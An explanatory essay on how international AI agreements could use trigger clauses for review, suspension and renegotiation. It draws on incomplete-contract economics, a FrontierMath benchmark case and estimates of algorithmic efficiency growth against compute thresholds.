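# Trigger conditions for review, escape and renegotiation in international AI agreements

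## What a trigger clause is and what it sets off

A trigger clause is a provision in an international agreement that gives the parties a right or a duty to act once a specified event occurs or a specified finding is made. The parties may, or must, reconsider the terms, suspend some of them, leave, or negotiate new ones. The event or finding is called the trigger condition, or trigger. States already use such clauses in arms control, trade and health agreements. An agreement to limit artificial intelligence (AI) would rely on them heavily, because AI can change a great deal between signature and the first review.

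In an example with invented numbers, a group of states agrees to ban training any AI model with more than 10^24 FLOP. FLOP are floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps a computer performs. A limit or reporting line set in FLOP is called a compute threshold. The states fear a system that can find and exploit unknown flaws in power grid software without human help. Their experts estimate that building one with current methods would take 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the limit.

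The experts also know that algorithmic efficiency improves, so a given capability requires less compute over time. They assume that the requirement falls to a third each year, the historical rate cited in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. At that rate, the dangerous system could be trained with less compute than the limit after about a year and a half, so the states plan to lower the limit in month fifteen. But by month twelve, a laboratory has a method that cuts the requirement to an eighth. It trains a model with 6.25 × 10^23 FLOP, well inside the limit, and the model can do what the limit was meant to prevent.

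Nobody has broken the agreement. The laboratory's government replies, perhaps sincerely, that the test results are exaggerated. A second government wants a lower limit this month, and a third no longer sees why it should hold its own laboratories back. Unless the agreement provides for this situation, the governments can accept a limit that no longer restricts much, break it, or look for a way to leave the agreement.

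### Review, escape, renegotiation, withdrawal

Review disrupts an agreement least. It is a formal reconsideration of the terms while they stay in force, so opening one changes nobody's obligations. In the example, the second government would get its meeting, and the laboratory could continue training in the meantime.

Escape goes further, because the agreement lets a party suspend some of its obligations for a time and remain a member. The third government might train above the limit for six months while still admitting inspectors. The others would at least know what it is doing and when it has to stop, though they may want the same freedom.

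Renegotiation is bargaining to replace or amend the existing terms. It can reopen issues the surprise did not affect, and a party that did badly in the original negotiations has a motive to declare the trigger met. Withdrawal is a party's lawful and complete exit, usually after a notice period. It belongs at the far end of the scale when the party is one of the two or three that matter. The order of renegotiation and withdrawal depends on membership, because a treaty with a hundred parties can survive the loss of a small one more easily than a fight over its central limit.

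### The six parts of a clause

Suppose the states in the example had added this sentence, also invented:

> If a majority of the technical panel finds, from the panel's own tests, that a model trained below the limit completes at least half of the agreed cyberattack tasks, any party has 60 days to call a conference to revise the limit. If the conference reaches no agreement within 90 days, the limit falls to one third of its present value until the parties agree on another.

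| Part | What it settles | In the sample clause |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | What somebody measures or observes | Share of agreed cyberattack tasks completed |
| Threshold or wording | How much is enough | At least half |
| Evidence | What counts as proof | Tests that the panel ran itself |
| Decider | Who rules that the condition is met | A majority of the panel |
| Clock | When the right opens and lapses | 60 days to call, 90 days to agree |
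| Default outcome | What applies if the parties fail to agree | The limit falls to one third |

The indicator here comes from a capability evaluation, a structured test of what an AI system can do. The states care about the test results only because they want to protect their power grids. A fact can be observable, meaning that the parties can see it, without being verifiable, meaning that somebody can prove it to an outside body with the power to rule on it. For example, a government may know from a spy that a rival's model can attack grids but be unable to prove it without exposing the spy. Drafters therefore use a proxy, a verifiable indicator that stands in for what the parties care about, although every proxy will fail to match it in some cases.

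Because the trigger only loosely matches the surprise it is meant to detect, it can be met when no real surprise has occurred (a false alarm), for instance because the tasks were easier than they looked, or not met when one has (a missed alarm). Raising the threshold from half the tasks to nine tenths gives fewer false alarms and more missed ones, and stricter rules of evidence have the same effect. Vaguer wording ("a serious increase in offensive capability") can catch events that nobody listed, but the parties then have to argue each time about whether it applies.

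Who decides whether the condition is met can matter more than all of this. Under a self-judging clause, the party that invokes the clause decides. The third government could then free itself based on its own reading of the tests, or without any tests.

The default outcome, meaning what happens if talks fail, shapes the bargaining from the first day. In the sample clause the limit drops if talks fail, so a government that likes the present limit has to offer something to keep it. If the old limit stayed in place by default, the same government could keep it by refusing to negotiate until the 90 days ran out.

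### Three kinds of surprise

A capability surprise is a change that the parties did not plan for when they made their agreement. The change can be in what AI systems can do, what it costs, or who can do it. For example, if the parties' timetable already allows for a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, an eightfold gain would be a surprise.

A capability jump occurs when a system does something the parties had expected much later or not at all, regardless of how much compute it used. Tests can reveal a jump if someone runs the right test on the right model. An efficiency gain may leave the frontier where it was but reduce the compute needed for an existing capability. Developers can then build models with that capability while staying under a compute threshold meant to catch them, and developers who could not afford the capability before can now reach it. Detecting an efficiency gain requires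 knowing both how much compute went into a model and how well the model performs.

A rival's breakthrough changes the balance between parties, or between the parties and an outsider. The developer has the best evidence of the breakthrough and the strongest reason to hide it, so the others must rely on intelligence and inference. Scher and colleagues identify two sources of this threat to their draft agreement, countries that never joined and covert state-backed projects inside countries that did. They concede that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of such a project against the risk of ending the agreement and building the forbidden system themselves.

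One event can be all three. In the example, the laboratory's efficiency gain was also a rival's breakthrough to a government that learned of it late.

### A measured case: FrontierMath Tier 4

One well-documented case, a mathematics test, helps show how likely a surprise is within the life of an agreement. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tests models on FrontierMath, a collection of mostly unpublished problems. Its hardest part, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the problems, each spending some weeks on a small piece of research and turning the result into a question that a computer can mark.

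The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 at its launch was about 5%, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). A few days after the launch, Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, gave 6.3% for the leading model and zero for several other well-known ones. The gap is trivial, since 6.3% is three of the 48 problems that Epoch AI kept private. 量子位 recalled that Epoch AI had written on its page of sample problems that AI might not solve some of them for decades. In September 2026, fourteen months after the launch, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the one remaining problem that no AI system had solved before. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 98%.

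The first and last scores in that climb come from different versions of the problem set. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected twelve of the original fifty problems and removed seven, leaving 43, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The faulty problems may have lowered the early scores, but they cannot account for much of the rise. Even if no model could have scored on any of those nineteen, three right answers out of the other 31 would have been only about 10%. Scores had also risen considerably before the correction. GPT-5 Pro had solved 13% of the original set, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

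Epoch AI also changed the test conditions. In November 2025 it multiplied the token budget, roughly the amount of text a model may read and write per problem, by ten because models kept running into the limit, according to the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems with their solutions. If that access had inflated the results, OpenAI's models should do better on those 28, but GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of them and 55% of the problems that Epoch AI had withheld. This suggests that the access didn't inflate GPT-5.4 Pro's score, though it is less direct evidence about Astra.

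The jump was narrow. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 problems that mathematicians had not solved, with a budget of $300 per problem, and Astra solved 3% of them. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found that Astra scored 164 on Epoch AI's combined index for software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. In September 2026, Astra would have triggered a clause tied to Tier 4, but not the same clause tied to the lead in software engineering.

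The institute that built the mathematics benchmark thought some of it might last for decades, but models got through all of it in little more than a year. A forecast that far off is a concern for anyone drafting an agreement. The MIRI draft provides for a review conference every three years, and the whole rise in scores would fit between two of them. However, a mathematics score doesn't measure danger, and one benchmark can't show how often such jumps happen.

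### No treaty yet, and one detailed draft

As of late November 2026, no treaty in force appears to limit the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. One of the nearest candidates, the Council of Europe's AI convention, instead concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It has been open for signature since September 2024. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and by September 2026 only the European Union had ratified it, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business press.

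United Nations talks on autonomous weapons ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to hold two more years of discussion but no commitment to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from their meeting includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump said on 19 November that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

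Proposals are easier to find. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of the field, cites a framework convention, a multinational consortium and a scheme under which developers would pause together based on evaluation results. The most detailed text is probably the MIRI draft of November 2025 by Scher and colleagues. A sister version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns that its writers are not policymakers and offer it as an illustration. Governments would certainly write their own treaty, but the MIRI draft is still useful because it is specific enough to test a trigger clause against.

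It aims to postpone artificial superintelligence until somebody can build it safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. People could keep using today's AI systems. States would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, gather larger groups of AI chips into monitored facilities, and restrict research that makes general models more capable or cheaper to train.

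The United States and China would lead, and the draft invites every other state to join them. Scher and colleagues reason that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that a pact between the two countries without enforcement elsewhere might hold for a couple of years.

MIRI's *Summary* puts an Executive Council in control. The Council would at first consist of only the two founders and act by unanimous consent, so either could block a decision. A Coalition Technical Body, led by a Director-General, would track chips, evaluate models and keep technical definitions up to date, subject to the Council's veto.

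The draft restricts research to prevent surprises and relies on a technical body to adjust the numbers when surprises arise anyway. Scher and colleagues believe the agreement would work if states adopted it now, but warn that new development methods could weaken it. For the worst case, MIRI describes an emergency power that lets the Director-General change a key threshold for up to thirty days before the Executive Council has to approve. The outline does not list the events that would count as an emergency.

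## Why the trigger cannot be fully written in advance

MIRI's outline leaves its emergencies undefined, which is not unusual. Most real contracts are vague or silent on significant matters, as Maskin and Tirole point out in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999), and the mandates of government agencies hardly mention events that might change what an agency can or should do. Economists call such an agreement an incomplete contract. A complete one would list every event that matters, state what the parties must do in each case, and let a court establish which event had occurred.

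The theory of incomplete contracts was developed in the 1980s to explain why parties to business deals leave gaps in their contracts and what they can do about them. Some of its remedies are weaker in a treaty because states, unlike businesses, usually have no court above them that can enforce the agreement.

### Four obstacles

Some events are missing from a contract because nobody could have described them in advance. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, give the example of a publisher that orders a fixed number of copies from a printer and then learns that another print run would be profitable. If the contract doesn't mention a further run, the owner of the press decides whether to print it. Grossman and Hart call this a residual right of control, the right to decide whatever the contract does not settle. They assume that the parties cannot specify such decisions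 beforehand but can easily bargain over them once the situation arises, because by then only a few details matter.

The states in the earlier example were in the same position as the publisher. Nobody had invented the laboratory's new training method yet, so they could not have described it, but they could have described its effect, which was a dangerous model trained below the limit. Writing a clause about effects takes much less foresight than writing one about methods.

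Other events are easy to imagine but take a lot of work to write down, since negotiators have to agree on definitions, tests and consequences for each one. *Trade Agreements as Endogenously Incomplete Contracts* (Horn, Maggi and Staiger, 2010) models trade agreements on the assumption that contracting uses up resources, so the best agreement may be an incomplete one. "Endogenously" means that governments in the model choose to leave the gaps. Horn and colleagues argue that the resources needed for contracting help explain several key features of real trade agreements. By the same reasoning, negotiators of an AI agreement may sensibly leave out a trigger that would take too much work to specify.

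A further obstacle is that the parties can all observe an event and still be unable to prove it to a court. Rubinstein and Wolinsky credit Grossman and Hart with first distinguishing observable events from verifiable ones. In Grossman and Hart's model, each manager sees what the other has invested in their joint business, but neither can prove it. Moore and Hart (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, say contracts are incomplete for the same reason, since the parties may be unable to describe events in enough detail for a court to verify later which one occurred.

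An AI agreement must also handle facts that only one party knows. A laboratory may learn what its model can do months before any foreign government suspects it. The classic models mostly leave this problem out. Grossman and Hart assume that both managers have the same information. Maskin and Tirole assume that both parties learn what has happened, though they conjecture that their main result would extend to cases where one party knows more.

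A remedy for one of these obstacles may do nothing for another, or make it worse. Broad wording covers events that nobody foresaw, but it gives a court fewer specific facts to verify. More drafting time helps with events that take a lot of work to describe, but it produces no evidence that they happened. Inspectors can show both parties what only one of them knew, and an agreed test can let them prove it.

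### Two states and a cap

A small example with invented numbers illustrates the losses these obstacles cause. States A and B have agreed to cap training compute. There is a 20% chance of a surprise, such as a breakthrough in a country outside the agreement, that A urgently needs to respond to and B does not. The table gives the value of each outcome to each state, on a common scale so that the values can be added.

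| Situation | The cap stays | A suspends the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Normal times (80%) | A 4, B 4 (total 8) | A 6, B −4 (total 2) |
| Surprise (20%) | A −3, B 1 (total −2) | A 0, B 0 (total 0) |

The two states do best together if the cap stays in normal times and A suspends it after a surprise. A perfect trigger would give them an average joint payoff of 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4, while a rigid cap with no trigger would give them 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × (−2) = 6.0. The trigger adds only 0.4, so the states would do better without it if negotiating and running it took more than that from their joint payoff.

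Suppose that A alone decides whether a surprise has occurred. A prefers suspension both after a real surprise, when it gets 0 instead of −3, and in normal times, when it gets 6 instead of 4. It will therefore claim a surprise every time, so its claim is no evidence that one occurred, and the agreement's average value falls to 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6.

If A needs B's consent to suspend and cannot pay for it, B always refuses, because suspension would take B from 4 to −4 in normal times and from 1 to 0 after a surprise. The veto then gives the same result as the rigid cap. If A can pay, they can agree on a price of 2 after a surprise, since A would pay up to 3 and B would accept anything above 1. In normal times they cannot agree, because A would pay at most 2 and B would want at least 8. With payment, A therefore gets permission only when the surprise is real.

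The states could instead tie suspension to a proxy, such as a test result that an outside panel can confirm. Let q be the probability that the proxy is right, and assume that it is equally reliable in normal times and after a surprise. The average joint value is then:

0.8 × [8q + 2(1 − q)] + 0.2 × [0q − 2(1 − q)] = 1.2 + 5.2q

This exceeds the rigid cap's 6.0 only if q is above 4.8/5.2, or about 92%. The threshold is high because a false alarm loses 6 units of value in the common case, while a missed alarm loses 2 in the rare case.

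If the cap makes A lose 30 after a surprise instead of 3, the rigid cap's average value falls to 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × (−29) = 0.6. The proxy's value becomes −4.2 + 10.6q, which is better than 0.6 when q is above 4.8/10.6, or about 45%.

A proxy less reliable than a coin toss can beat the rigid cap here only because a loss this large makes the rigid cap so bad. Even letting A suspend whenever it likes is worth 1.6, and the proxy has to be right about 55% of the time to beat that.

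| Rule | Joint value if A's loss is 3 | Joint value if A's loss is 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect trigger | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Rigid cap, or B's veto without payment | 6.0 | 0.6 |
| A decides alone, without payment | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Proxy that is right 90% of the time | 5.9 | 5.3 |

On these numbers, states that expect only mild surprises should be reluctant to add a trigger based on a doubtful test, while states that fear a disaster should accept a fairly crude one. The percentages depend heavily on the assumed 20%, which nobody could estimate well for AI.

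### Making honesty pay

Maskin and Tirole argue that parties may not need a proxy. If both know what has happened, a contract can give each of them a reason to report it truthfully, even though no court could check. The parties only need to forecast how well each might do, not the events themselves, and they can fill in the physical details later. Their "irrelevance theorem" is that, under certain conditions, rational parties who cannot describe events in advance can do as well as parties who can.

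Their scheme works through announcements, challenges and fines. A stripped-down version for the two states, with A's loss back at 3, could run like this:

1. A announces a surprise. If B accepts the claim, A suspends the cap and nobody pays anything.
2. If B challenges, A pays B a fine of 10. A must then either keep the cap or suspend it and pay a further 2.5 to a third party.
3. If A keeps the cap, the challenge has succeeded and B keeps the 10. If A suspends, the challenge has failed and B pays 20 to the third party.

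The choice in step 2 reveals whether A lied. Suspension is worth 3 to A after a real surprise but only 2 in normal times, so A will pay 2.5 for it only if its claim was true. A false claim would leave A with 4 − 10 = −6, instead of the 4 it would get by being honest. B would end with 14 instead of −4 by challenging a lie, but would lose 10 by challenging the truth. So A tells the truth, B accepts it, and neither pays a fine.

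The fines are essential because they reveal the difference in how strongly A and B care. A prefers suspension and B prefers the cap whether or not a surprise has occurred, so if they could bargain only over the cap, they would behave the same way in both situations.

Even so, reports cannot reveal some facts. Maskin and Tirole imagine a worker whose widgets come out blue if he works and red if he shirks. The colour affects nobody's preferences, so no scheme of reports can reveal it, and the contract can use it only if somebody thought of colour beforehand. An AI agreement might face the same problem with blame. If A's carelessness caused a surprise, that may not change what either state now wants, so the parties would have to write the relevant evidence into the clause from the start.

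### Why the scheme may fail

The fines only work if the parties expect to pay them. Suppose that A lies in normal times and B challenges. A has already paid 10, and it now chooses suspension, which adds 2.5 to what it owes but makes the challenge fail, so B owes the third party 20. Both states would then rather cancel the contract, restore the cap and keep the money between them. If they share the saving equally, A ends with 7.75, compared with the 4 it would have earned by being honest.

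Hart and Moore (1999), in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts*, answered Maskin and Tirole with a model meant to give contractual incompleteness a rigorous basis. In their model, nobody can stop the parties from replacing the old contract with a new one. Maskin and Tirole acknowledge that, under some conditions, the best contract is then no contract.

Maskin and Tirole reply that the parties could register the contract publicly and carry out the scheme before an arbitrator. They could also add a clause that makes a party pay a large penalty to the other if the other reveals a second, secret contract, so that each has a reason to inform on the other. Maskin and Tirole also show that if a party dislikes risk, a fine of random size can deter it from making false challenges without giving the other party a reason to sabotage true ones.

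These are good answers for two companies, but two great powers can amend their treaty whenever both want to, and it is hard to see who would hold them to the original or collect a large fine from either. Scott makes a similar objection even for ordinary contracts in *The Law and Economics of Incomplete Contracts*, because such schemes depend on perfect and costless enforcement and courts often lack the information they need. Maskin and Tirole built their mechanism to show what rational parties could achieve in principle, not for practical use, and they think explaining real contracts may require a theory of people who are less than fully rational.

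Doubt about the facts is a separate weakness. Suppose that A always knows whether a surprise is real, while B's intelligence service is wrong one time in a hundred. If B expects A to be honest and A's claim contradicts the intelligence, B will conclude that its service is wrong. B won't challenge the claim, because it loses 10 if it challenges a true one. But then A can lie safely, so complete honesty cannot last. In a case this simple, the damage could be small, with A lying rarely and B challenging some of the time.

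Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, studied the Moore–Repullo mechanism, the scheme of announcements and challenges whose conditions Maskin and Tirole use in their proof. They found that arbitrarily small doubts can stop the mechanism from producing even approximately truthful reports, and that the parties can settle into behaviour that leads to bad outcomes. They also proved that any scheme in which the parties move in turn is fragile in this way when its goal fails a technical condition called Maskin monotonicity.

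*Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016), a Bank of England staff paper, reports that many rules used in practice fail that condition. But it questions whether Aghion and colleagues allowed for too many kinds of uncertainty. It considers only a narrower class, because each party typically knows its own preferences better than anyone else does. That assumption is reasonable for two governments that each know how badly they want to suspend a cap.

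It is less reassuring about the facts behind those preferences. The faulty problems in FrontierMath Tier 4 stayed in the test for almost a year, and governments arguing over a secret model would probably have less evidence to work with.

### What the parties can still write

Despite these objections, the parties can still use proxies, settle who has the right to decide, and plan how they will renegotiate.

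A proxy suits a surprise that both sides can see but cannot prove, if keeping the old terms would do enough harm to justify some mistakes. But adding proxies does not always help. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart (2023) argue in *More is Less* that parties sometimes leave out events they could easily describe. Covering an event gives the parties less to argue about when it happens, but its terms also become a reference point for what each side thinks it deserves, which can obstruct bargaining when something else happens. For example, suppose a treaty cuts the compute limit to a third after a cyberattack test. After a surprise in biology, a government may insist on the same cut, or refuse a larger one, even though the figure makes no sense there.

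Decision rights cover the events that no proxy anticipates. Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, defines a decision right as the right to pick a decision from an allowed set. Grossman and Hart show that if the parties have the same information and can bargain without cost, they will reach the efficient decision whoever holds the right, though the holder gets a larger share.

The two states illustrate this, assuming they always split the gains from a deal equally and would each get 0 without an agreement. With B's veto, A averages 2.8 and B averages 3.6. If A has the right to suspend, it can demand payment in normal times for leaving the cap in place, so A averages 7.2 and B averages −0.8. The total is 6.4 either way, but B would refuse to sign an agreement that gave A this right, because B would do better with no agreement.

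A veto can be almost as bad for A. If the cap would cost A 30 after a surprise, and the two sides split the gain from suspending it equally, A pays B 15.5 for permission. A's average gain from the whole agreement is then only 0.1. Economists call it hold-up when one party waits until the other has no good alternative, then demands a higher price for its consent.

Hold-up can also discourage useful preparation, which is Grossman and Hart's main concern. In the example with a loss of 3, suppose A could spend 0.3 in advance on secure facilities that would make suspension worth 2 to it after a surprise instead of 0. The average benefit is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, which is more than the 0.3 spent. But under B's veto, A has to share the gain and expects to keep only 0.2, so it will not build the facilities. If A held the right to suspend, it would keep the full 0.4 and build them, but it could also extort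 B in normal times.

Planned renegotiation is meant to limit that power in advance. Moore and Hart note that parties can partly make up for an incomplete contract through the provisions they build into it. *Agreeing Now to Agree Later* (Hart and Moore 2004) treats a contract as a list of outcomes. The parties promise not to consider anything off the list and bargain freely over what is on it. An AI agreement could, for example, let its members renegotiate the compute limit within a stated range but rule out any deal that ends inspections.

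A long list of permitted outcomes leaves room to adapt, but as Hart and Moore explain, it can weaken the incentive to invest. A government that thinks everything may be reopened has less reason to move its chips into monitored buildings. A short list protects that investment but may exclude the outcome the parties later need.

The parties could also fix the compensation for suspension in advance. If A may suspend the cap at any time by giving B something worth 2.5, A will do so after a real surprise, when suspension is worth 3 to A, but not in normal times, when it is worth only 2. B receives more than the 1 it loses, but cannot demand more once A urgently needs to suspend the cap. Neither party has to prove anything, so the rule works even if only A knows that the surprise has happened.

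The difficulty is choosing a price between what suspension is worth to A in normal times and what it is worth after a surprise. With a loss of 3, that range runs only from 2 to 3, so a small misjudgement would make the price useless. With a loss of 30, it runs from 2 to 30, and the states could set a workable price with only a rough idea of each other's interests. They would still need a form of payment that a powerful state would hand over, such as a trade concession or a deposit it made when it signed.

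## Compute thresholds and gains in algorithmic efficiency

Drafters of AI agreements usually use training compute as a proxy for a model's abilities. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit the abilities themselves, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict these before training a new model. Developers can predict compute because they choose the model's size and the amount of training data in advance. Training a standard language model takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it trains on. A model with 20 billion parameters and 8 trillion tokens would need about 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24.

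Other governments can check compute more easily than most of what a laboratory does, because large training runs need thousands of expensive, specialised chips. The MIRI draft requires states to keep any group of chips more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 processors in declared facilities. Sixteen H100s at full speed would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24, so a group of chips small enough to be kept elsewhere could not easily be used to break the ban.

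The unit of compute needs a careful definition because chips can do arithmetic at different levels of precision. The MIRI draft counts the raw total of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. Developers now do much of their training in 16-bit or 8-bit formats, so a government could argue that most of a training run did not count under Miotti's definition.

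### How a limit loses its force

If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, a capability that needed C operations at signing will need this many after t years:

C(t) = C / g^t

Suppose that states set a limit of 10^25 FLOP because training a model with a capability they fear takes exactly that much compute. The table shows what happens over three years, the interval between review conferences in the MIRI draft, at four published rates of algorithmic efficiency gain. At signing, sixteen H100s would need about twenty years to train the dangerous model.

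| Yearly growth in efficiency (g) | Compute needed after three years | Time on sixteen H100s at full speed | Time until the limit is ten times too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP | 9 months | 25 months |
| 6 | 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 5 weeks | 15 months |
| 16 | 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP | 2 days | 10 months |
| 60 | 4.6 × 10^19 FLOP | 49 minutes | 7 months |

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives two conditions for a training threshold to work. Models trained below it must be harmless, and training dangerous models must require large, monitored groups of chips. Lowering the threshold can restore the first condition but not the second. If sixteen chips can train a dangerous model in two days, states also have to find and monitor much smaller groups of chips. Barnett expects control through compute to become infeasible at some point if efficiency keeps growing, for example once a single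 consumer graphics card is enough to train such a model.

A late correction also does not remove the models developers trained in the meantime. Barnett argues that a state might be unable to prove to others that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model, even if it had. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

The formula assumes steady growth, but efficiency can also jump. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Conversely, g would fall below its historical value if the MIRI draft's research restrictions worked.

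### Where the growth rates come from

The rate of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted an equation to about 231 models from 2012 to 2023. The equation predicts a model's error in predicting the next token from its number of parameters, the amount of its training data and its date. It allows each parameter and training token to contribute more to performance in later years. The paper found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a factor of about 2.7 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3.

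Other fields give some support for this rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a halving time of nine months for image recognition. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues measured only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, and left out the improvements that developers make to a model afterwards.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at the rate of 6. They placed 179 models on one scale of capability, using scores from 38 benchmarks, and then assumed this relationship:

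capability = k × ln(F) + b

Suppose a model's capability is k ln(F) + b, where F is training compute, k is how much capability rises with ln(F), and b rises as methods improve. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed to reach a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). With Δb = 0.297 and k = 0.168, that factor is about 6.

The weak point is k, because estimating it requires models that differ in size but share a training recipe, and the researchers had enough data for only three families of Meta's Llama models, twelve models in all. Using each family separately gives a rate of 5 for the first Llama family, 4 for Llama 2 and 20 for Llama 3.1. Allowing for the uncertainty within each family, the range runs from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50.

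The two highest rates come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which measures catch-up, or how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls once some model has reached it. For each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks, the paper fits a line through the models that set a new record for reaching that score with the least compute. The median line falls by a factor of 16 a year. A weighted average, using weights the author chose by judgement, gives a factor of about 60.

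*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* includes individual trend lines with annual efficiency gains ranging from a factor of 2 to about 30,000. The steepest line starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less, but the post acknowledges that the efficiency gain was not developed in that week. It forecast a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

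Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, objected that the result depended largely on Grok 3 and one large Llama model. When the author reran the analysis without them, the average fell to 44, the median stayed at 16, and Shah withdrew that objection. He still thought the estimate was too high, partly because developers increasingly tune their models for benchmarks, but he agreed that 3 was too low for catch-up.

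Catch-up is the closest match to what a treaty needs, because a compute limit is meant to keep a particular capability out of reach. It may exaggerate the danger from a capability that no model has yet reached, since developers who catch up often learn from the larger model that got there first. At the frontier, compute seems to matter much more than method. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models and attributed 80–90% of performance differences there to compute. This is a good argument for using a compute cap to prevent new capabilities, but a much weaker one for using it to contain existing ones.

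A compute threshold might also stay adequate for one dangerous capability for years while it fails for another. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used older models to predict the best score that newer ones would reach with a given pre-training compute budget. The predictions held up well on four of six tasks, but in mathematics the best attainable score kept rising.

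### Why efficiency makes a poor trigger

A treaty could try to address this with a trigger based on efficiency itself, such as allowing any party to demand a review once efficiency had grown more than tenfold within a year. Governments could then disagree in good faith about whether the trigger had been met, because serious estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. A government that wanted the review would cite MIRI's estimate of 16, and one that opposed it would cite estimates of 3 or 6. A neutral expert might not be able to settle the dispute, since Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about 10, right at the threshold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

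The parties would also have to agree on which developers' efficiency the trigger should measure. Mertens and colleagues found that methods shared across the industry cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or by a factor of three to four per year. But among smaller models, some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others. Over roughly the same period, the least compute needed for a fixed, fairly low score fell by a factor of 50 among major developers and by nearly 8,000 with small developers included. A trigger tied to the industry's average efficiency could miss a dangerous model from the most efficient laboratory. If the trigger were tied to the most efficient model instead, one bad compute estimate could set it off.

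Algorithmic efficiency at a given date may vary with the scale of training. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If gains generally grow with scale, a rate measured in small experiments could be badly wrong near the treaty's limit. Gains could also shrink with scale, and the evidence comes from runs far smaller than any a treaty would restrict.

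Companies' prices are easy to observe but hard to use as an indicator of algorithmic efficiency. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes that the price of a fixed capability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the benchmark and the score. These falls also reflect better chips and changes in how companies price their services.

Automated warning systems have a similar reliability problem. Ho and colleagues tested whether their *Rosetta Stone* scale could detect a sudden acceleration in AI capabilities. On simulated data with moderate noise, it usually detected a doubling in speed within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in an average of 38% of the simulations without one. They recommend treating a detection as a reason to investigate further. A detection might therefore justify opening a review, but hardly a suspension.

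Such a clause would be hard to apply even in good faith, as the argument between Shah and MIRI's author shows. Both predicted the least compute that any model would have needed to reach a score of 65 by 29 September 2026. A year earlier, the figure was 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's author predicted 1.9 × 10^23 and Shah 3 × 10^23, which is close for two people who disagreed about the method. But the 80% interval given by MIRI's author spanned a factor of 100. Settling the forecast also requires a reliable compute figure for the winning model and an unchanged index, and MIRI's author expected the index to change.

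The parties could open a review when a model trained below the limit passes an agreed capability test, as in the sample clause at the start. They would then not need to estimate g, which would avoid most of these arguments.

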